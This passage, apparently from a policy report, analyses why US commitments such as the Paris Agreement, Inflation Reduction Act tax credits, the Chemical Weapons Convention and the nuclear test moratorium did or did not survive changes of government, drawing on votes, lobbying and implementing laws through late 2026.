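National projections have the same attribution problem. Reuters' *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance* reports that America Is All In and the University of Maryland estimate American emissions could fall as much as 46% below their 2005 level by 2035. That total includes the effects of market trends and cheaper technology as well as state policy. The University of Maryland (2025) had earlier estimated a cut of up to 56%, but only if states did more and the federal government returned to climate policy after 2028. Both estimates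 are below the 61–66% cut that Biden promised.

### Reassuring other governments

The coalitions may have mattered more abroad, by persuading other governments that American emissions cuts would continue. No other country has left the Paris Agreement. The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026) reports that even Argentina under Javier Milei, an ally of Trump, has stayed. But other governments had their own reasons to stay, including cheap solar power and the chance to sell clean technology. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, told Carbon Brief in *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* that an American departure would have been a serious threat ten years earlier but no longer was.

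The more tangible help has been money and expertise. The United States used to pay about 22% of the core budget of the UN climate convention, the 1992 treaty under which the Paris Agreement was adopted. When Trump's second administration stopped paying, Bloomberg and other donors promised to cover the gap. American universities formed an alliance to raise travel money for scientists working on the UN's climate science reports, whose authors include 55 from American institutions.

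Researchers have also tried to replace the national emissions data that the federal government stopped reporting to the UN in 2025. *Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States*, an unofficial inventory designed to continue the federal series, puts net emissions in 2024 at about 5.3 billion tonnes, 0.2% more than in 2023. But it relies on federal energy statistics, and such estimates would be much rougher if the government stopped collecting them.

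Action by states, cities and firms does not replace a national pledge. According to *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026), the UN estimated in October 2026 that the world would warm by 2.6°C this century if other countries kept their pledges, 0.3°C more than a comparable estimate a year earlier. Harlan describes abandoning the American pledge as the country's most consequential action on the climate.

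### Rejoining in 2021, and why it may be harder next time

The first US exit from the Paris Agreement lasted 107 days. Members could not give notice of withdrawal in the agreement's first three years, so the Trump administration waited until November 2019. The exit took effect a year later, on the day after the presidential election, and Biden sent the paperwork to rejoin on his first day in office.

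Biden had promised in his campaign to rejoin, and he needed nobody else's consent because Obama had treated Paris as an agreement that a president could join without the Senate. The coalitions therefore probably deserve little credit for the quick return. They could plausibly claim to have made Biden's new target more credible by keeping up state policies that he could count towards it, though this contribution would be hard to measure.

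Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office, and this time only the one-year notice period applied. The United States is now the only country to have left the agreement twice (Newsmax, *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement*, 2026). On 7 January 2026, Trump also signed a memorandum on leaving 66 international bodies, including the UN climate convention.

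| Treaty | Notice given | Membership ends | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement, first exit | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 | 19 February 2021 |
| Paris Agreement, second exit | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | None so far |
| UN climate convention | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 | Still a member |

The memorandum did not by itself end US membership of the convention. The dates in the last row come from the official notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), and they mean the country is still a party in early December 2026. The list of 66 also includes the Commission for Environmental Cooperation, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*. The three North American governments created that commission alongside NAFTA, and exporters had little reason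 to defend it. The administration has not withdrawn from the Kigali Amendment.

Leaving the convention matters because only its members can belong to the Paris Agreement. The Senate approved the convention unanimously in 1992, and Obama and Biden relied on that approval to join Paris without a vote, according to Associated Press' *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026). A future president would have to rejoin the convention, which takes 90 days, and then Paris, which takes another 30.

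Lawyers disagree about whether the Senate would have to vote again. Jean Galbraith of the University of Pennsylvania argues that its 1992 consent still stands, and Oona Hathaway of Yale thinks the case for this view is very strong. She points out that President Carter took the country back into the International Labour Organization in 1980 without asking Congress. Michael Gerrard of Columbia cautions that no court has tested the theory. Depledge thinks a new vote is necessary, and that there is therefore "no way back now". Approval would require two-thirds of the Senate. The treaty backed by refrigerant makers got that in 2022, but a climate treaty almost certainly would not.

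The states had no good way to stop either exit. The Supreme Court declined in 1979 to decide whether a president needs the Senate's consent to leave a treaty, and presidents have since left treaties without it. Congress could pass a law against leaving, as it did for NATO in 2023, but a president might challenge it in court.

### Federal action against state laws

In his first term, Trump mostly attacked the states' climate policies one at a time. His Justice Department sued California in 2019 for linking its carbon market to Quebec's, arguing that only the federal government may make such arrangements with foreign governments. A federal judge ruled for California in 2020.

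The second Trump administration challenged a broader range of state climate policies from the start. In April 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to find and stop state laws that hindered American energy production, citing California's carbon market as one example. Within weeks the Justice Department sued New York and Vermont over laws that charge oil companies for climate damage, and sued Hawaii and Michigan to stop them from taking oil companies to court.

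Congress did more immediate harm to state policy. California needs federal permission to set its own emission standards for cars, and other states may then copy them. About a dozen had copied its plan to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035. Together, these states were a large enough market to influence what manufacturers built for the whole country. In June 2025 Trump signed a congressional resolution cancelling the permission, and California and other states sued the same day. Carmakers had invested in meeting the rule and might have defended it, but they lobbied for the resolution through their main trade association.

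### A large delegation without a seat at the talks

The UN's annual climate conference, COP31, opened in Antalya, Turkey, on 9 November 2026. For the second year running, the US federal government sent nobody. America Is All In brought about 120 people, more than many national delegations. They included governors Gavin Newsom of California, Tim Walz of Minnesota and Michelle Lujan Grisham of New Mexico, and former officials such as John Kerry. Most were Democrats, and none took part in the formal negotiations, according to UA.News' *Over 120 US state and local leaders arrive at COP31 in Türkiye*.

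The two coalitions and a group of mayors promised to work with the UN on tracking American emissions and on its next review of global progress, due in 2028. The Los Angeles Times counted 24 governors and 350 mayors behind the promise. Walz said his state was acting "with no help from Washington". Newsom acknowledged the limits of this approach, saying "There is no substitute for national leadership."

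The delegates could report that Democrats had won control of both houses of Congress and a majority of governorships the week before the conference. *Blue Wave May Usher In New Era Of State Climate Action* (Mehta 2026) described environmental groups looking to the newly won statehouses for stronger climate laws. But Trump keeps his veto until January 2029, and the exit from the convention takes effect less than two months after the new Congress first meets.

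Other governments had heard similar promises before. Yassamin Ansari, a congresswoman from Arizona, told the conference that Democrats had called Trump's first term an aberration and said "that it would not happen again". The Marshall Islands' environment minister said state and local decisions could make a major difference, but that his country looked to the United States for leadership. Kerry believed humility could win back trust. According to Resources' *America's Great Global Governance Withdrawal Risks Global Climate Action*, doubts about the American commitment are likely to last for the foreseeable future.

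Those doubts are reasonable. If each party reverses the other's decision, a partner deciding whether to build an expensive steel plant has to plan for both outcomes, and at least two more presidential elections will take place before a 2035 pledge comes due. There is no clear sign from the conference that the unofficial Americans changed anybody's plans. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the conference overran and ended without its main agreement, which the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected.

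### Defenders from one party

In April 2017, a map of farming areas helped persuade Trump to stay in NAFTA because many of the farmers had voted for him. The Alliance could not make a similar appeal, since most of its states had voted against him and its best-known governors were his political rivals. He could ignore them with little political risk and perhaps even gain from a public fight.

Party explains only part of this. Trump won five of the Alliance's states in 2024: Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Their governors could have warned him about local losses, but leaving Paris did not close a factory or a foreign market. Republican senators voted for the Kigali Amendment when manufacturers in their states expected to gain from it. They had no comparable reason to defend Paris, so its active defenders were mostly people who already cared about the climate,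 who in American politics are now mostly Democrats.

Paris also did little to create these defenders. California's climate laws were older than the agreement, and most governors who joined the Alliance already favoured such policies. Trump's announcement gave them a reason to organise, much as the winners in Melnick's model react only when a candidate proposes to leave. In Spycher's terms, Paris has become a differentiation treaty in the United States, which only one party would ratify. The coalitions can help that party resume climate policy when it returns to power, but they have not protected US membership of the agreement under the other party.

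The United States has left the Paris Agreement, and its membership of the UN climate convention is due to end in February. Congress never passed a law to implement Paris, so supporters had no such federal law to defend. State laws have lasted better, and California and Washington still run their carbon markets.

In February 2026 the EPA repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for federal limits on car emissions. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's climate office and dismissed its negotiators, leaving little federal budget or staff for climate diplomacy.

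The conduct of private firms is the hardest to judge. Companies still build solar and wind farms where they expect to profit, but the banks dropped their pledges with few consequences. The UN's report of October 2026 named the United States as the major exception to a slowdown in the G20 countries' emissions in 2025. Harlan attributes this partly to a cold winter and to the electricity demand of new data centres, neither of which had much to do with the Paris Agreement.

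## Clean-energy investors and the repeal of US tax credits

Few American companies stood to lose money when the United States left the Paris Agreement, but many stood to lose a great deal if Congress repealed the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, President Biden's main means of meeting the country's Paris pledge. The Act offered nearly $400 billion by early estimates, mostly as tax credits, which reduce the tax bills of, for example, companies that build wind farms or make batteries and households that buy electric cars. No Republican voted for it, and Vice President Kamala Harris had to break a tie in the Senate, according to Brasch's *Was Jon Ossoff the 'deciding vote' in 2022 Inflation Reduction Act passage?* (2026). The lawmakers who wrote the Act expected investment in Republican districts to protect it after Biden left office, but Congress repealed much of it in July 2025.

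### Carrots before sticks

The strategy had an academic basis in *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (Meckling, Kelsey and colleagues, 2015), which argued that governments should subsidise clean industries before penalising polluters. A carbon price makes companies pay for the greenhouse gases they emit. Its costs are concentrated on those companies while its benefits are spread widely, so the companies usually manage to block or weaken it. Subsidies create companies that profit from climate policy and can lobby for a carbon price later.

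The evidence was that nearly two-thirds of the 54 countries, states and other jurisdictions that had adopted carbon pricing before 2013 had started with a guaranteed price for renewable electricity or a requirement to generate some. But a government that cares about the climate would probably begin with the easier policy anyway. A better test would also count the places that began with subsidies and never adopted a carbon price.

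### Where the money went

Bharat Ramamurti, who worked on the policy in Biden's White House, said officials had designed it so that "a lot of the investment would flow to redder communities" (Olorunnipa, *Biden's climate law boosted red states. Their lawmakers are now gutting it*). In December 2024 Biden predicted that senators from Republican states would stop Trump from undoing the policy.

The investment did go where he hoped. *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the Republican-held districts' share at 85% of investment and 68% of jobs, but gives no source. In *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act*, two Oxford researchers, Mihan and Fankhauser (2025), counted $327 billion of $421 billion in announced private spending in those districts, or 78%. Republicans held only about half the seats, so either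 investment figure shows a strong tilt toward their districts. Wind, sun and cheap land would probably have drawn much of the money there without political design.

Mihan and Fankhauser also named 32 House Republicans who might oppose a full repeal. They scored members on the investment in their districts, how competitive their seats were and their environmental voting records. Fourteen of the 32 had signed a letter in August 2024 asking the Speaker to keep the credits. The Republican majority was so small that a handful of these members could have blocked a bill. Mihan and Fankhauser warned that party leaders might win over even the signatories, but thought a large-scale repeal would be difficult.

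Their own data gave a reason for doubt, since only two of the 25 Republicans with the most clean-energy investment in their districts had signed the letter. Of those 25, 23 held seats rated solidly Republican, so they had little to fear from a general election. The signatories mostly came from more competitive seats.

### The vote of May 2025

In March 2025, 21 House Republicans wrote to defend the credits. By mid-May, when the bill was taking shape, only 14 signed a second statement, not quite the same 14 as in the Oxford list. On 22 May the House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA* reports that 13 of the 14 voted for it, and that the other, Andrew Garbarino, missed the vote but would have voted for it too. If one of the 13 had switched, the bill would have failed, unless party leaders had votes in reserve. Elliott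 reports in *House Republicans' 'Big Beautiful Bill' Might Kill Jobs* that the 14 districts had $40 billion of investment and 43,000 jobs at risk.

Olorunnipa reports that Republicans represented 17 of the 20 districts due to gain the most investment from the Act's manufacturing credit, and all 17 voted for the bill. The House passed the Senate's version in July by 218 to 214. Only one of Mihan and Fankhauser's 32, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, voted against it. He objected to its cuts to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and his district had no clean-energy investment in their data.

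Quiet lobbying won some concessions. House leaders kept the credits for biofuels after members complained, and senators removed a proposed tax on wind and solar projects hours before their vote. Senators also gave developers about a year to start construction.

### What the law ended, shortened and kept

Congress treated the technologies very differently, as the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Assessing the Energy Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* explains.

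| Technology | Change made in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Electric cars, new and used | Credits ended on 30 September 2025 |
| Household solar panels and heat pumps | Credits ended on 31 December 2025 |
| Wind and solar farms | Credits only for projects begun by 4 July 2026 or finished by the end of 2027 |
| Factories making wind turbine parts | Credit ends after 2027 |
| Factories making solar and battery parts | Credit kept, ending by 2033 |
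| Critical minerals | Credit had no end date, now shrinks from 2031 |
| Clean hydrogen | Deadline to begin construction moved five years earlier, to the end of 2027 |
| New nuclear and geothermal plants, grid batteries | Full credit kept for projects begun by 2033 |
| Existing nuclear plants | Credit kept, with limits on Russian and Chinese fuel after 2027 |
| Carbon capture | Credit kept, and raised for companies that use the gas to extract more oil |
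| Biofuels | Credit kept and extended to 2029 |

New rules also deny many of the surviving credits to companies with certain ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Because China dominates the solar supply chain, this could exclude many solar firms.

Most of the industries that kept their credits had allies in the Republican party. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress's "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments* (2025) notes that both parties support nuclear power and that geothermal firms use some of the oil industry's technology. Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, publicly defended the geothermal credit. Farmers support biofuels, and carbon capture can help oil companies produce more oil. There is less evidence that these industries were better organised than wind and solar. Geothermal plants produced only 0.4% of American electricity in 2023, so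 the industry can hardly have outspent wind and solar companies on lobbying.

Cost is another possible explanation. The economist Noah Kaufman points out in the Center's analysis that subsidies for emerging technologies are fairly cheap because companies have built few of them. Wind and solar provide most new generating capacity, so ending their credits saves the government far more. Nuclear and geothermal fit both explanations.

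The credit for solar and battery factories was expensive and had few ideological supporters among Republicans, so neither low cost nor ideology explains its survival very well. It was also the credit most closely tied to factories in Republican districts, which makes it the best evidence that local investment protected any of the credits. But manufacturers receive the credit for each component they sell, so a factory that loses half its orders because solar farms or car buyers lost their own subsidies also loses half its credit.

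### Factories that did not exist yet

Many of the promised factories were still plans. In Mark Amodei's Nevada district, half of an expected $15.2 billion in investment was pending when he voted on the repeal, according to Elliott. A company that has only announced a plant can still cancel it, and has no workers there with jobs to defend. In Illinois, by contrast, some Republicans with nuclear plants in their districts voted for a 2021 climate law that included subsidies for such plants. The legislature passed it days before one of the plants was due to close.

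Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd doubt that more time would have helped. In the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, they study two battery plants that Ford was developing in Michigan and Kentucky. Local leaders welcomed the jobs but mostly credited their states, which had spent decades trying to attract a carmaker to the sites. Ford had announced the Kentucky plant in 2021, before the Act passed.

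Many interviewees also thought the plants were safe because the companies had already spent so much on them. That belief gave the neighbours a reason not to fight for the policy, even though sunk investment gives owners more reason to do so. In December 2025 Ford said it would move both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

Opponents organised faster. They already lived near the sites, while most of the future workforce did not. In August 2024, three challengers who campaigned against the Michigan plant won seats on the local township board. Two plants are too few to generalise to the whole country, but they suggest that waiting for a factory to open may not be enough to build local support.

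### Voters who thanked their governors

*Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns* (Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley, 2026) combined three national surveys from 2024 with public statements about more than 300 projects. People who lived near a project were more likely to have noticed it but no more likely to credit Biden. Overall, 49% gave some credit to their governor and 41% to Biden (DeSmith, *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks*). Companies and governors spoke about the projects most often, and they mostly praised state and local officials. Companies may have wanted to avoid offending the next president, but their caution also made the law harder to defend.

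Democrats gained no visible electoral benefit. Bergquist and Shepherd compared counties that received clean-energy factories with similar counties that did not, and found no increase in support for Harris in 2024. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, finds no consistent gain or loss in presidential, congressional or governors' elections.

These findings explain why voters did not mobilize to defend the credits. They are less damaging to Meckling and colleagues' theory, which depends mainly on companies. A battery maker knows which law reduces its taxes, even if nearby residents do not. The bigger problem for the theory is that companies knew they benefited from the credits and still failed to stop the repeal.

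### Party loyalty and the solar-tariff vote

House Republicans had settled on repealing parts of the Inflation Reduction Act long before clean-energy factories could influence their votes. Brookings' *What will happen to the Inflation Reduction Act under a Republican trifecta?* records 53 such repeal votes by October 2024. Trump called the credits a scam and attacked Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had criticised the bill. Tillis then announced that he would not run again.

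Suppose that, for a member of Congress in a safe seat, defying Trump raises the risk of losing the party's primary by 20 percentage points, while letting a factory close raises the risk of losing the general election by two (both numbers are invented). A member who wants to keep the seat will let the factory close, and might do so even if the factory were five times the size.

Members do sometimes vote against their party over local industry. In 2023 the House voted on whether to overturn Biden's pause on new solar tariffs. Most Republicans wanted the tariffs and most Democrats did not, but 12 Democrats and eight Republicans voted with the other side. The CSIS analysis finds that each solar factory in a district made its representative more than twice as likely to support the tariffs, and that this helps explain which Democrats broke with their party. It finds no significant effect for solar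 developers, who wanted cheap imported panels.

That vote concerned a single issue, and a member could present either side as good for American business. In 2025, a Republican who wanted to save the credits had to vote against the party's tax cuts, its border spending and most of the president's programme. The comparison suggests that local factories can sway votes when defecting carries little political risk. The evidence is weaker for Republicans, whose eight defections did not follow the measured strength of local solar developers.

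Republicans also needed money because they wanted to extend the expiring 2017 tax cuts while limiting the deficit (Phenomenal World 2025). Most of the Inflation Reduction Act's credits had no ceiling, so the more investment they attracted, the more they were expected to cost and the more a repeal would save. Mihan and Fankhauser cite cost estimates of $730 billion and even $1.2 trillion. By contrast, the AIM Act limits HFCs at almost no cost to the Treasury, so repealing it would not help fund the tax cuts. Repealing the AIM Act would also normally take 60 votes in the Senate, whereas a budget bill needs only a simple majority. The Inflation Reduction Act had passed as a budget bill, and Congress could dismantle it in the same way.

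### Each industry for itself

Clean-energy companies had different interests to defend. Solar manufacturers and developers had fought each other over tariffs, and in 2025 the nuclear, biofuel and carbon-capture industries could keep their credits while wind and solar lost theirs. The separate successes of those three industries probably made a joint defence less likely, though there is little direct evidence of what their lobbyists agreed to.

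*Building Winning Climate Coalitions* (Trachtman, Inal and Meckling 2025) examined climate laws in Colorado, Illinois and New York after Democrats won full control of all three states in 2018. Even in these friendlier conditions, clean-energy firms worked mainly on the clauses that affected their own business. Environmental groups did most of the campaigning, and unions and electric utilities often decided whether a bill could pass. Supporters used labour standards and compensation to win them over or at least keep them neutral. About two-thirds of the 32 people interviewed came from environmental groups, who may overrate their own part. Still, the result fits poorly with co-author Meckling's own earlier theory, which relied on the new industries to lead.

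Divisions can also weaken the opponents of climate policy. Kupzok and Nahm (2024) argue in *The Decarbonization Bargain* that some polluting industries now support green spending because they could use the money to cut their own emissions. The 2025 law shows how limited that support can be, since a company that wants money for carbon capture has no need to defend tax credits for wind farms.

### If the subsidies had lasted

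Supporters of the strategy have not given it up. The Roosevelt Institute (2025), a progressive think tank, still recommends subsidies before carbon taxes. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (Luo and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature Climate Change, simulates the American energy system to 2050. Wei Peng, who worked on that study, calls the Inflation Reduction Act an "incomplete sequence" in *What About Emissions?*.

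The model in *Policy Sequencing Towards Long-Term, Deep Decarbonization* (Peng, 2026) compares a carbon price starting in 2025 with several paths that begin with subsidies. If the carbon price in 2050 would be $100 a tonne without earlier subsidies (an illustrative figure), the model's percentages imply the following prices for the same total emissions.

| Policy path | Carbon price needed in 2050 |
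|---|---|
| Carbon price from 2025 | $100 |
| Subsidies to 2030, carbon price from 2035 | $111 |
| Subsidies to 2040, carbon price from 2045 | Up to $140 |
| Interrupted subsidies to 2040, carbon price from 2045 | $167 |

Steady subsidies cut energy emissions in 2030 by 32% from their 2015 level, and interrupted subsidies cut them by 24%. However, oil and gas use stays fairly high until the carbon price takes effect. The industries most likely to oppose that price would therefore still be large, which makes it less likely that subsidies alone would weaken them.

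The researchers chose the date of each policy themselves, so the model can't show whether subsidies make a carbon price easier to pass. The phrase "incomplete sequence" also doesn't explain why the sequence stopped. The subsidies were supposed to create enough support to survive a change of government, and Peng's advice to make the next ones durable doesn't solve that problem.

### Half a statute

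Companies could claim the credits whether or not the United States belonged to the Paris Agreement, so even successfully defending the credits would not have protected US membership. Some of the credits remain, mainly for nuclear, geothermal, storage, carbon capture, biofuels and certain factories.

Agency rules changed quickly. In August 2025, the Treasury made it harder for most wind and solar developers to prove that they had begun construction in time. Spending was even more vulnerable. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered agencies to stop paying out the Act's funds, and The New Republic reports that the EPA cancelled a grant to Climate United, a non-profit lender, because the agency's priorities had changed.

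Private investment has held up better in some sectors than in others. Wind and solar can now compete on cost in many places, and developers who began work by July 2026 can still claim the credits if they finish within the time allowed. Projects can be much less secure when their customers have lost subsidies too, as with Ford's battery plants.

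## Implementing laws, agencies and laboratories in arms control

The clean-energy companies that lost their tax credits in 2025 had money at stake. Few companies make money from arms control, so its defenders are more often officials, lawyers and weapons scientists. Two American commitments depend on them: a ban on chemical weapons that Congress wrote into law, and a halt to nuclear tests that has lasted since 1992 without a treaty in force to require it.

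### Why the chemical industry accepted inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids its members to make, keep or use chemical weapons and obliges them to destroy any they have. Many of the ingredients are also used in medicines and pesticides, so the treaty's body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), inspects civilian plants too. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association supported the treaty despite these inspections. *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997) quotes one of the association's leaders as saying that every senator he lobbied acted surprised to hear of its support.

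The association had worked on the treaty for close to 20 years. Its president, Fred Webber, testified at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing published as *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) that it had at first shared many of the critics' worries, above all that inspectors would take trade secrets. It therefore helped write the rules on inspections and record-keeping, and then tested them. The resulting treaty required fairly little of most companies. Senator Joe Biden, whose state of Delaware depended on chemicals for half its manufacturing, gave the committee these estimates.

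| Chemicals | Who has duties | Americans affected |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons, and ingredients with almost no commercial use | Producers and users | 11 sites |
| Schedule 2: ingredients with limited commercial use | Producers and users, mostly above one ton | Fewer than 35 sites |
| Schedule 3: ingredients with wide commercial use | Producers and traders above 30 tons | About 100 sites |
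| Other organic chemicals | Producers above 200 tons, or 30 tons for some types | Up to 1,800 companies, most of which only fill in a short form |

Companies also faced a penalty if the United States stayed out of the treaty. Members must restrict trade in the listed chemicals with non-members, a rule that American negotiators under Reagan and Bush had demanded. The restriction would become a complete ban for Schedule 2 chemicals three years after the treaty took effect. FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC*, a fact sheet in favour of ratification, repeats the association's estimate that $600 million a year was at risk. That was about 1% of the industry's $60 billion in chemical exports, so the trade rule probably explains the urgency of the 1997 lobbying better than it explains the two decades of work. The industry also had a reputation to protect. Webber spoke of its special responsibility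 to stop others from turning its products into weapons.

The committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, objected that the association represented only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who thought the paperwork would protect big companies, which could cope with it, from smaller competitors. The suspicion was reasonable, because executives from DuPont, Atochem and ICI had signed the association's letter to the Senate, and all three companies had profited from the Montreal Protocol's ban on a cheap product.

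But company size does not explain the split very well. A third of the association's members had sales below $100 million, and FAS's *Business backs the CWC* quotes support from a second association, which had 260 mostly small manufacturers. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical in Houston did fear that a visitor could learn the company's methods just by seeing how it arranged its equipment. Biden replied that inspectors could make at most 20 visits a year to companies of that type. If they chose at random among 1,800 companies, each would have about a 1% chance of a visit in any year.

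### The vote of 1997 and the law of 1998

The Chemical Weapons Convention was due to take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States joined. On 24 April the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, with 29 of the 55 Republicans in favour. The armed forces had little to lose, because Congress had voted in 1985 to end production of chemical weapons and start destroying the old ones. They destroyed the last of them in July 2023. The Senate also attached 28 conditions, one of which claimed a right to make reservations that the treaty forbids. Clinton's *Message to the Congress on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) certified on 25 April that he had told the other members about that condition.

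Congress took another eighteen months to pass the law that the treaty required, the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. The Act makes it a crime for anyone in the country to make or possess a chemical weapon. It names the State Department as the "national authority", the office that deals with the OPCW, and lets the president decide by executive order which agencies write the detailed rules. President Clinton gave most of the work with industry to the Commerce Department. Its tasks include issuing the rules, obtaining inspection warrants and helping companies prepare for inspections, according to its *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. The State Department reviews and approves the reporting rules, as a note in the U.S. Code explains.

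The industry benefited from the Act. If an inspector leaks a company's trade secrets, the company can sue the US government, which cannot claim immunity. Once the company shows a plausible case, the government must disprove it. The president must then impose sanctions for at least ten years on any foreigner responsible. Congress also allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. Both clauses weaken the treaty, because other governments can claim the same exceptions.

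### What would remain if a president left

No president has tried to leave the Convention. If one did, the commitment would come apart in stages:

1. **Notice.** The president would give 90 days' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and name the extraordinary events that made it necessary. Congress would not have to vote.
2. **Membership.** After 90 days the United States would lose its vote in the OPCW, and other members would have to apply the trade limits to American companies.
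3. **The criminal ban.** This would stay in force until Congress repealed it, much as the AIM Act would still bind refrigerant makers after an exit from the Kigali Amendment. The Act defines a chemical weapon in its own words and lists nerve agents such as sarin and VX by name, so a prosecutor would not need the treaty to identify them.
4. **Its constitutional basis.** Defendants would have a new argument. The Supreme Court has let Congress pass laws to carry out a treaty that it might otherwise lack the power to pass. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), three justices doubted that this power covered a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's door and car. Without a treaty, prosecutors would have to rely on another power, most plausibly Congress's power to regulate commerce.
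5. **Inspections.** These would stop. The Act gives access to inspectors from the OPCW and sets up no American inspectorate to replace them.
6. **Reporting.** The Commerce Department's rules would remain on the books until it withdrew them. But companies send in their figures so that the OPCW can check them, and could argue that nobody now needed the reports.
7. **Import limits.** The Commerce Department enforces these under an emergency powers law, so a president could drop them by order.

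The ban on private chemical weapons would therefore remain in force if the United States left the convention, but the means of checking industry would be lost. It is less clear whether the ban would apply to the Army, because the Act's definition of a "person" includes states and foreign governments but does not name the federal government. Even if it did not apply, a president would need money from Congress to make new nerve gas.

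### A test halt without a treaty

The United States conducted its last nuclear test on 23 September 1992. Within days, a new law allowed only a few more tests and none after September 1996, unless another country tested. India and Pakistan did so in 1998, which lifted the ban. President Clinton had already signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it is not in force, partly because the United States has not ratified it. So for most of the time since 1992, the testing moratorium has lasted because each president chose to continue it.

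In the early 1990s, the directors of the laboratories that design and maintain US nuclear weapons (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) wanted to keep testing, at least for a time. The plutonium and explosives in a warhead change with age, and the directors would have to vouch for aging warheads without testing them. Their opposition could have made ending tests difficult. The Clinton administration offered them the Stockpile Stewardship Program, with a promised budget of about $4.5 billion a year.

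Under this programme, scientists take apart a few warheads of each type every year to see what has changed. They test the components separately and feed the results into computer models, which they check against records of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests. In tunnels in Nevada, they also use ordinary explosives to squeeze small amounts of plutonium, too little to start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The programme paid for some of the world's fastest computers and for a giant laser at Livermore, which in 2022 produced more energy from a fusion reaction than it delivered to the target.

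The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the laboratories, received about $19 billion for weapons work in 2024. After adjusting for inflation, that is roughly twice the amount originally promised, although much of it now pays for new warheads and factories.

Each of the three directors also has a formal duty to assess the weapons every year and say whether a test is necessary. Congress wrote this into law in 2002 and required the energy and defence secretaries to pass the reports to the president unaltered. None of these annual reviews has led to a test. A president can still order a test for political reasons, but would find it hard to claim that the scientists had asked for it.

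### The Senate defeat of 1999

On 13 October 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the test-ban treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority to pass. Six days earlier, the laboratory directors had testified that they supported stewardship but would not promise that it could replace testing for ever. Some of the programme's main machines were still years from completion. Pete Domenici, a Republican from New Mexico and the laboratories' most powerful supporter in the Senate, voted against the treaty.

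Domenici's vote shows that the laboratories' interest lay in the stewardship budget, which they depended on and could keep without the treaty. The chemical companies would have lost trade if the Chemical Weapons Convention had failed in 1997, but Los Alamos lost nothing when the Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999. The two votes also differed in that senators cared more about nuclear weapons than about old nerve gas, and relations between Clinton and the Republicans had worsened since his impeachment.

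Part of the treaty's verification system operates anyway. A commission in Vienna runs a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, over 30 of them American. The George W. Bush administration opposed the treaty and withheld money for on-site inspections, but it kept paying for the network, whose data helped American intelligence regardless of the treaty's status.

### The order of October 2025

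In late October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so all the time without nuclear explosions. A few days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions either.

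The State Department read the order differently. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary for arms control, said the United States was ready to carry out low-yield tests to match those it accused China and Russia of conducting (Tandon 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). His main evidence was a small seismic event near China's test site in June 2020. The think tank CSIS found no conclusive evidence of an explosion. The head of the test-ban organisation said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but that its monitors could detect only explosions equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

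Yeaw's superior, Thomas DiNanno, told senators in March that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). He did not rule out underground explosions. On 30 September the NNSA (2026) set off a large chemical explosion in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. Trevithick (2026) explains in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that it imitated a "decoupled" test, in which a large cavity muffles the shock. There was no public sign of an American nuclear explosion by early December 2026.

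The laboratories have made it possible to keep the weapons without testing. Otherwise, a president would have faced pressure to test long before 2025. Their work also gives the United States a lead in nuclear knowledge that it could lose by testing. *Experts* (Losey 2025) reports warnings that other countries would follow an American test and catch up. But it is unclear how much credit the laboratories deserve, because a president could also have held back for simpler reasons. Under existing policy the NNSA needs up to three years to prepare a full test, Nevada's members of Congress object, and the original order was too vague to carry out. The laboratories would probably receive more money if testing resumed.

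### Do treaties last longer than other agreements?

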